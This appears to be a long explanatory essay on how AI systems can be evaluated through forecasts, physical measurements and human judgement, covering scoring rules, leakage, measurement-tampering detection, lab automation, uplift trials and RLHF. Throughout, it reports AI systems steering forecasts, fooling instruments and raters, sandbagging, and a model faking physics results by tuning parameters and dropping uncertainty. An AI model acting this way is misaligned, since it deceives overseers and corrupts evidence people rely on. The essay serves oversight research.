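A forecast can be checked against an answer that didn't exist when the forecast was made. Suppose a system says on 1 March that a bill has a 30% chance of becoming law by the end of the month. However good the system is at finding keys and decrypting files, there is no answer to leak or copy that day. By 31 March there is an answer, and a parliament has a record of it. Forecasters call the later event and someone's ruling on it the question's resolution. The system can't revise its forecast afterwards if it has sealed the forecast or a tournament has stored it.

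The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such questions to test human experts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people, the "superforecasters", who were consistently good. Harford thinks the method suits AI systems because they share the experts' talent for plausible self-justification, which can be checked by whether their predictions turn out right.

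### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is the Brier score. If $p$ is the announced probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

$$B = (p-y)^2,$$

so lower is better. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the forecast scored $(0.05-1)^2 = 0.9025$. Someone who had shrugged and said 50% would have scored 0.25. A single bad score proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen one time in twenty, and evaluators therefore average over many questions.

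The Brier score makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because someone who believes 60% expects the same score from announcing 100%.

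Another common measure is calibration, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how it can penalise a useful forecast. Before a conclave of 100 cardinals, one forecaster gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five wins. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of who is more likely to win. The second looks miscalibrated because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favours the second forecaster, with an average of about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

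However, a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants a good expected score. Someone who wants to finish first may do better by gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on one election with even odds, and lower scores are better. An honest forecaster answers 50% on each and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler picks a winner, answers every question with 0% or 100%, and scores 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, but half the time the gambler beats every honest entrant. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to gambling for first place like this. They think it unclear whether language models do the same, but the top system on a long leaderboard is probably overrated either way.

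### Bots against people in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a Cup open to both people and AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer edition still under way, a bot was first and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to the news agency AFP, and no AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

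Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and it picks the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that a lucky streak there doesn't count. For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

$$100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right).$$

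Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the bots against the professionals. The bots would score roughly that if they had given 49.9% to each event that happened and the professionals had given 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, which corresponds to about 41% against 50%. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance ($p = 0.935$). The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten outscored every bot.

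ForecastBench, which Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from databases, such as whether a share price will rise, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it had extrapolated that parity would come in November.

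Harford reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and language models without special tuning just over 61. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always predicts 50% would score 50. The index corresponds to $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the average Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, so 68.9 means a $B$ of about 0.097. The adjustment matters a lot because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the current systems answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

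A system can also copy other people's forecasts before the answer exists. On market questions, it can report the current price as its own forecast, and Paleka and colleagues point out that this alone would match the human crowd. They suggest giving every system the price and measuring how much each one improves on that price. Unresolved questions therefore protect against leaked answers, but a good score may still partly reflect other people's forecasts.

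### Testing on past questions

Waiting for events takes months or years. Researchers who want faster results use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events and try to restrict it to information available at an earlier date. But the answers already exist and can leak to the model, which is the problem forecasting was meant to avoid.

The choice of question sometimes reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher includes the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the researcher already has the answer can deduce that it is "no" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in ways that made forecasting unnecessary.

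Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can hint at their own answers. Newspapers mostly report what happened, and the questions can be oddly specific. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask this beforehand, which suggests that the answer is yes. On one dataset of such questions, even weak classifiers used hints like this to get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

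Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Nobel Peace Prize winner Nihon Hidankyo, restricting results to before October 2024, and found a page dated January that mentioned the prize. The owner had presumably updated it since. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles on American electoral procedure. The articles may have been old, but the engine's ranking seems to have reflected the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

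Even without a search tool, a model may have been trained on information from after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o, which has an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October, but the example shows why a stated cutoff is weak protection against leakage. The model's release date is a much safer limit. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) covers how to measure leakage and adjust scores for it.

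Models could have used these leaks, and no one can tell from a backtest score alone whether they did. Paleka and colleagues do not prove that the leaks inflated any published claim.

### When a forecast changes the event

An honest forecast gets the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that already states this assumption. The assumption often fails in practice. If a respected AI system predicts a fall in a share price, people may sell and cause the fall. Researchers call this performative prediction. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, it adds a path from the forecast through the event to the score.

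Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what a forecaster gains along that path. Suppose investors read a system's forecast of whether a start-up will get funding, and announcing $p$ makes the true chance

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

If the system announces 50%, the chance becomes 50%, so the forecast is correct. This is the only such forecast, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If the system announces 0%, the chance falls to 20%. It then scores 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, an expected score of 0.20. Announcing 100% raises the chance to 80% and also gives 0.20. For any announcement, the expected score is

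$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$. The honest forecast is the worst one available. The system does better by making the world more predictable, and the score gives it no reason to care whether the start-up gets its money.

This is steering rather than fabrication, because everything in the record is true. An evaluator who looked only at average Brier scores would think the system had become better at forecasting. But a calibration check over many questions would reveal the steering, since a fifth of the events the system called impossible would happen.

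The problem is harder when several honest forecasts are possible. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right if published. An accurate forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, so these give 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A system choosing the forecast with the best (lowest) score would avoid 60%, but 10% and 90% would score equally well and both pass any calibration check, even though the bank would probably be safe in the first case and probably fail in the second.

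How much this matters depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. In a milder version of the start-up example, suppose the honest forecast is 30% and each percentage point in the announcement moves the true chance by only a tenth of a point. The highest-scoring announcement is then 27.5%, and the true chance becomes 29.75%, a difference few people would notice. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

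Better scoring rules help only a little. For yes-or-no questions, some proper scoring rules can bring the score-maximizing forecast as close to an honest one as the evaluator likes. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might learn very little about forecasting where accuracy counts less. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

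Changing how the system learns may be more practical. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome's probability fixed while the system adjusts its forecast, then updating that probability and repeating. In the start-up example, an initial forecast of 90% makes the true chance 74%. The system then lowers its forecast to 74%, which makes the true chance 64.4%, and so on towards 50%. It becomes honest because training never rewards it for influencing the event. If several honest forecasts exist, as with the bank, the starting point determines which one it reaches. An outside evaluator who sees only the forecasts can't tell whether the developer trained the system this way.

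### Acting on the event or the ruling

A model that only answers questions can influence events through the people who read its answers, while an agent can also influence events directly. For example, an agent might forecast a 95% chance that a software project will accept a certain change this month. If it can submit the change and write to the maintainer, it could then try to make the forecast come true. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 pressed a real maintainer to accept its code in this way, though for a different purpose and without success.

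An agent that can influence the outcome it forecasts may still be honest. If it announces 95% because it knows what it is about to do, a scoring rule that rewards honesty won't discourage this. The evaluator can instead ask about outcomes the agent can't influence, such as next month's rainfall or a census result from another country. This works well as a test of general forecasting ability, but it excludes many of the questions people most want answered, which tend to be about companies, prices, elections and AI.

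Someone also has to rule on what happened, and that ruling can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues mention that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways, and Alexander complains that people on prediction markets game the resolution criteria. When money or a model's ranking depends on the outcome, whoever makes the ruling may come under pressure, which an AI agent could apply as well as a person could. Some researchers have a language model with a search tool make the ruling, with error rates of 1 to 5% in one project. A forecaster that could influence what that model reads could fabricate the ruling.

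Even random errors distort honest forecasts a little. If a proportion $e$ of rulings are the wrong way round, an event with true chance $q$ gets a "yes" ruling with probability

$$e + (1-2e)q.$$

With $e$ at 3%, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 1% chance gets the best expected score by announcing 3.9%. Published statistics are the safest basis for deciding the outcome, provided the question specifies the source and the exact figure in advance. ForecastBench's database questions have this advantage, although market questions test judgement better.

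### A forecast that nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to stop a forecaster gaining from its own influence. The evaluator asks for a forecast, then uses a random draw to decide whether anyone will see it. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, a machine hides the forecast, waits for the event and scores the system. Otherwise people read the forecast and the system gets no score. The system's reward is therefore

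$$R = \begin{cases} S(p,y) & \text{if nobody reads the forecast} \\ 0 & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule on which higher is better. The forecast can't affect the event in the only case that counts, so the system does best by announcing the chance it expects if nobody reads the answer. Armstrong calls this a counterfactual oracle. In the start-up example, it would have no reason to announce 0% or 100%.

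The design has several drawbacks. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, getting 100 scored forecasts takes about 10,000 questions, and nobody could use the forecasts that were scored. Raising $\varepsilon$ speeds up the scoring but wastes more answers. Each forecast is also conditional on nobody reading it, so it can be wrong once it is published. If the start-up's chance is 30% without any announcement, the oracle will forecast 30%, even though publishing that forecast will raise the chance to 38%.

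The design also requires that nobody read the hidden forecasts. The random draw and the sealed store become part of the evaluation, and an agent that could reach either would have a reason to tamper with it. The design removes only the influence of the answer itself, so a system that can act on the event in other ways can still make its hidden forecast come true.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator who can't wait for the outcome can look for contradictions among a system's forecasts. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that a law will pass by June and a 30% chance that it will pass by December. They can't both be right, because a law that passes by June has also passed by December. A natural measure of the error is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the system. They could sell it a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the law passes by June, and buy one from it for 30p that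 pays £1 if the law passes by December. They would make at least 10p whatever happens, because the December ticket pays out whenever the June one does.

Consistency checks need no answer key, and a program can generate thousands of them from ordinary questions. They can also reveal when a model is confused. Paleka and colleagues note that models have not been very consistent, which is one reason to doubt that they follow the strategy of betting everything on one election result.

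But passing the checks shows only that the forecasts are consistent with each other. A system that imagined a single future in complete detail and gave 100% to everything in it would never contradict itself, and almost all its forecasts about uncertain events could be wrong. The checks also lack the independence that made forecasts attractive, because the system writes every number that goes into them. If it recognised related questions, it could adjust its answers until they agreed. A failed check is useful evidence that something is wrong, but forecasts that pass must still be compared with what happens.

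### What accuracy shows about alignment

Forecasting accuracy mainly measures ability. A system with harmful aims needs good forecasts at least as much as a harmless one, since it has to predict what people will notice and how they will respond. A poor score isn't reassuring either, because a system can deliberately do badly on a forecast as easily as on any other question.

An evaluator may learn more from the pattern of errors. Suppose a system forecasts elections and prices accurately but repeatedly underestimates the chance of accidents involving its own developer's models. Bias is one possible explanation, but AI is also especially hard to forecast. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A fairer test would compare the system's errors with those of forecasters who have nothing at stake, on the same questions.

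An evaluator can also ask a system to forecast its own conduct, such as how often it will falsely claim next month to have finished a piece of work. The system can influence this outcome, which would normally be a reason to reject the question but is acceptable here, because a system that forecasts 0% and then makes that true has behaved as the evaluator wanted. If it forecasts 5% and the rate turns out to be 5%, it is at least predictable. Someone still has to read the sessions and count the false claims, which involves all the difficulties of measuring real use.

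Time is the larger obstacle. A new system must wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. It can appear on a preliminary one after about ten days, but scored only on database questions that resolve quickly. Detecting small differences between good forecasters also takes many questions. In Metaculus's spring comparison, 99 questions left an uncertainty of about 3.6 points either way, and reducing that to one point would take around 1,300. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 appeared within about two months of each other, so a model's successor may be almost ready by the time the model is ranked.

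The questions most relevant to a release decision are also conditional. A developer wants to know how likely a serious incident is within a year if it releases a model, and how likely one is if it doesn't. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters. Later events can settle only the forecast for the option the developer chooses. If it releases the model, a year of use will provide some evidence about the first forecast, but too late to affect the decision, and the second will never resolve.

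## Physical experiments and instruments

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training a simulated robot to grasp objects, using the method described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot started by acting at random. Occasionally, a person watched two short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. The software inferred from these choices what people wanted and trained the robot to do more of it. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

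The video was accurate, so the robot influenced the evaluation without fabricating evidence. It didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because one camera gives a poor sense of depth and training rewarded anything that looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distances.

A physical measurement can often settle a question much sooner than a forecast can, and nothing an AI system writes will change whether a hand is holding an object. But evaluators still depend on instruments and on whoever decides where to point them.

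### Detecting false measurements

Extra instruments don't help if the system can fool all of them at once, as the code in the diamond vault could. Roger and colleagues built that example to test whether an evaluator could use a model's activations to detect when the instruments had been fooled. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements. To predict that a sensor will show a missing diamond as present, the model may have to represent the trick in its activations, where a detector could find it.

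The examples are split into a trusted set and an untrusted set. Trusted cases are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. Untrusted cases are harder, and in some of them all the measurements are positive even though the outcome never happened. Roger and colleagues call these fake positives. A detector can train on the measurements in both sets, but it gets no labels showing which untrusted positives are fake. Its score is the AUC, which here is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one.

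Besides the vault programs, there are stories written by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target, artificial text-editing tasks, and short functions with test cases. In the stories, an auditor checks the profit by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. Some of the fictional AIs plan to fool the auditor, one of them with a forged copy of the website.

One detection method uses failed tampering as training data. If two of the three measurements show the diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered. The method trains a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applies it to cases where all the measurements agree. Another method trains a probe to distinguish untrusted positives from trusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look less like the trusted ones than real positives do. Roger and colleagues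 also tried erasing the direction in the activations that shows whether all the measurements are positive. A probe then trained on the trusted set has to rely on other information, which might be whether the diamond is actually there.

On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set. On the stories, the probe for inconsistent measurements did best but fell far short of a nearly perfect detector trained on the true answers. The probe also beat the baselines on the text-editing tasks. On the functions, the most realistic of the four problems, the baselines did better than the new methods, and both the model's predictions and the detector trained on true answers were poor. That dataset also contained no failed tampering that left strong evidence. This gap is worrying because a system that tampered only when sure to succeed would leave no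 failures to learn from.

Later work has not closed the gap. In a follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the researchers argue that detecting measurement tampering should be easier than the general problem of training a strong model with labels from a weak one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) flagged cases in which a model's internal features differed from those in its training environment. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and they recommend the approach only where little is at stake. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares cases by whether they depend on the same parts of the network, but it too needs a trusted set of normal examples. Laboratories have an equivalent in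 reference samples, whose contents they know before measuring them.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates a fault in a reading from a change in the thing being measured. A false reading changes only the number on the display, while a real change can affect everything that depends on the thing measured. If an agent makes a thermometer show 80 °C without heating the water, wax in the water won't melt. The agent would have to falsify every consequence that somebody might check, which is a good reason to measure consequences with equipment it doesn't control.

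Some sensors give false readings without any tampering, and a robot can learn to exploit them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates this with a running robot whose motion sensor fails when the robot hits the ground hard at speed. The failure adds a bonus of ten times the contact force to the robot's reward. The researchers judge the robot by its reward before the bonus. They know this true value because they wrote the simulator, but nobody can look it up in a real laboratory.

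### From sample to published number

To test whether a newly designed molecule binds to a target protein, for example, somebody first chooses which molecules to make and what to compare them with. A person or a robot mixes the samples, and an instrument measures some property of each, such as how brightly it glows. Analysis code subtracts the background, discards faulty samples and averages the rest. Somebody then decides which averages go into the paper.

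AI systems now take part in every stage of this work, and at any stage they could change the published number without affecting how the molecule behaves. For example, they could choose a weak comparison, discard inconvenient samples as faulty, or report only the experiments that worked.

A Google research system covers most of these steps. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the system designs molecules, schedules experiments on a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and revises its designs. Its software keeps a digital copy of the bench, including the liquid in each well, and checks instructions for mistakes such as collisions before the robot carries them out. It also saves video and a log of every run.

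In one screening experiment with the protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control showed that the molecule didn't recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

A control is a sample that differs from the test sample only in the thing under study. The signal from binding is then roughly

$$S = R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{control}},$$

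where each $R$ is an instrument reading. Suppose a new molecule reads 900 with the target and an older one reads 500. If they read 880 and 100 without the target, the new molecule's signal is only 20 and the older one's is 400. All four readings are correct, but someone who saw only the first two would pick the wrong molecule. An AI system that chooses the controls can therefore mislead people without touching an instrument. Google describes its system as a prototype, and people still review the designs, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

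At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a robot scientist called Eve combines language models with automated reasoning to study brewer's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. Experimental results can contradict a hypothesis, but when the same system chooses the question and interprets the results, its validation is weaker evidence than a repeat by another laboratory.

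Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, describes a month-long project by Google and the company Molecule.one. AI systems helped choose a promising area of chemistry, planned the experiments, ran them on automated equipment and analysed the results, though the project still needed people.

Confirmation is more convincing when someone other than the designer runs the test. Drug Target Review (2026) reports on several peer-reviewed studies from early 2026 in which researchers made AI-designed molecules and tested them in preclinical settings. Developers had previously judged their work mainly by computational benchmarks, so they could improve their scores without knowing whether the molecules would work.

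Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, says that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is often anecdotal. Each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas checking a mathematical result by computer costs almost nothing. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This gives the AI one less way to influence the outcome, but it still controls the record, so the laboratory should also keep the raw instrument files somewhere the AI can't edit.

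Raw files still need interpretation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in reading experimental data and notes that ordinary laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A system with a preferred answer could resolve each ambiguity in favour of that answer without any single decision looking wrong.

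### Invented results

The best-documented case of a model inventing scientific results comes from theoretical physics. In a post known as "vibe physics" on Anthropic's website, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation about the debris from particle collisions. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself and gave Claude only written instructions. After three days he had a professional-looking 20-page draft.

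When he read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. It had also left one of the three sources of uncertainty out of an uncertainty band because it judged that source too large, and had then smoothed the curve. When asked to verify its formulas, it produced documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. By then, asking it to look for more mistakes no longer turned any up.

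Schwartz caught these problems by going through every step and asking for the field's standard cross-checks, each of which exposed further bugs. The most serious error was in the central formula, which Claude had carried over from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to confirm this. He also had models from OpenAI and Google check the work. They and Claude caught one another's errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent checks would have been.

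The final plot, which Schwartz confirmed was correct, looked similar to the faked one, so a reviewer who saw only the published figure could not have told which version was genuine. Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may fake results less. The write-ups in Epoch AI's tests of later models were misleading mainly by omission. Schwartz's project also involved calculations and simulations rather than laboratory work, so no test on a physical sample could have contradicted the result along the way.

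Nobody had asked Claude to fake anything. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports on a different test, in which simulated users made requests ranging from genuine curiosity to blatant academic fraud. All versions of Claude resisted repeated requests for fraud better than the other models, while versions of Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. One of the test's two creators works at Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. Refusing to help a dishonest user is evidently a different trait from admitting to an honest one that a calculation has failed, so a good result on the first is weak evidence of the second.

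### A trial at the laboratory bench

Evaluators can also measure a model's physical effect through the people it advises. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 had access to the internet alone. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity without human guidance.

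Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The model group succeeded more often at one of these tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis added after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that model access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

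The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models beat those without on seven of eight benchmarks. But the models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could offer.

A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that some of the help was also wrong. In one task of the laboratory trial, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 12 completed the task. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate in the manual part was as high as 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, which put the rate at 21% and made the manual work seem to be the main obstacle. The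 order forms were an accurate record of what people had requested, but not of what they used.

The trial measures the help the models gave, and a model that sandbagged could have given much more. Suppose 6% of novices succeed without a model. The model's best advice would raise that to 30%, but it deliberately gives mediocre advice that raises it to only 7%. Every laboratory measurement would be genuine, and a trial with 100,000 people would estimate the 7% very precisely, but the results would not show that the model could have raised the rate to 30%. Similarly, the upper limit of 2.62 allows for chance differences between participants but not for help that a model withheld.

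Nothing suggests that the models in this trial sandbagged. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models struggled with poorly written questions and made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, which looks like ordinary inability. This evidence came from reading the conversations and comparing the models with newer ones, since success rates alone don't show whether bad advice was deliberate. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do has to combine a trial with other methods, such as training the model on correct examples.

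Even with an honest model, the result depends on the people using it. METR (2026) notes in a commentary on the trial that such studies measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. That skill may improve for months after the model's release.

### Safeguards and their price

Several of the safeguards scientists already used against biased experimenters also apply to AI systems. Blinding keeps the people who judge a result from knowing which answer would favour their hypothesis. In one trial, two coordinators collected the samples from both groups and mixed them before passing them on, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used a model. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for one task. This would normally look suspicious, but they still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold that favoured either.

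A laboratory can blind an AI system by giving it coded samples to analyse without revealing which contain its own designs. Someone else has to keep the record of which code belongs to which sample. The method fails if the system can recognise its designs from the data, which seems quite possible when each molecule has a distinctive signature.

Preregistration means publishing the planned outcome and analysis before the results are in. It limits the choice of what to report. If a treatment does nothing and an agent tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent discovery is

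$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Registering an analysis plan in advance matters more for AI systems than it did for people, because an agent can run 20 analyses in minutes. Like a cryptographic commitment, a registered plan is useful only if someone compares it with the final report. Registration also works poorly for exploratory research, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen some data.

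Independent replication gives the strongest protection, since another team repeats the work with its own samples, instruments and code. A molecule that binds only in its designer's laboratory will probably fail to bind in the second one. But the second team has to be independent in practice, because two laboratories that use the same model to write their analysis code may make the same mistake.

METR puts the cost of the novice trial at $1.9 million and says it occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since some biology benchmarks cost a similar amount. It suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests are still reliable. This proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has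 published the weights.

### Alignment questions an instrument can answer

Evaluators can answer a few questions about an AI system's conduct with physical measurements. If a laboratory agent reports that it made five milligrams of a compound, a technician can weigh the contents of the tube and test whether they are that compound. If the agent had orders not to make a certain substance, a separate laboratory can test the equipment for traces of it, and an inventory can show whether ingredients are missing. An independent motion sensor can show whether a robot stopped when someone told it to. A power meter can show whether a computer that should be idle is doing a lot of work, though not what the work is.

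These checks are most useful when the agent has already made a claim that the measurement could disprove. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a spill or a badly calibrated scale, so evaluators need repeated measurements before they treat the mismatch as dishonesty. Evaluators also learn only about the occasions they measured. If a robot stops on command in a hundred trials, the sensor's readings would be the same whether the robot stopped because it accepts the command or because it had detected the sensor.

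## Human judgement and human outcomes

A motion sensor can show whether a robot stopped, but no instrument can show whether an AI system's advice helped someone, so evaluators need people. They can ask people for their judgement of a system or track outcomes for the people who used it. A system that talks to its judges can change their judgement without improving anything else, but outcomes are usually harder to change.

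Developers also use human judgements for training, as they did with the simulated robot that held its hand in front of the camera. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For language models, developers train a second model to predict people's ratings, and train the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings.

### Convincing without being correct

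Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar failure in text. One small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For each task, the model answered the same 250 questions before and after RLHF. The 45 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

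Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could also check the evaluators' judgements. They trained one version of the passage model with ratings specific to this task and another with general preferences from a website where people compare chatbots.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
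| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't getting lazy. But its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

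Approval therefore became weaker evidence that a program was correct. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and evaluators approve 80% of the correct ones. An approved program then has a 73% chance of being correct at the earlier rate of false approvals, and a 63% chance at the later rate.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll identify serious problems with this experiment. The training software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the model that supplied the reward never saw the passages. Neither model could tell right answers from wrong ones, so the model being trained could learn little except how to sound right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and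 the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness.

The critics repaired only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the study with people. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because human judges often lack information too. But the paper doesn't mention this, and the limit makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The human evaluators still approved more wrong answers after the training, so a model can learn to get errors past people who are trying to catch them. This seems most likely where the source of the reward can't check the answer, which will happen more often as tasks get harder.

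### Learning which users to mislead

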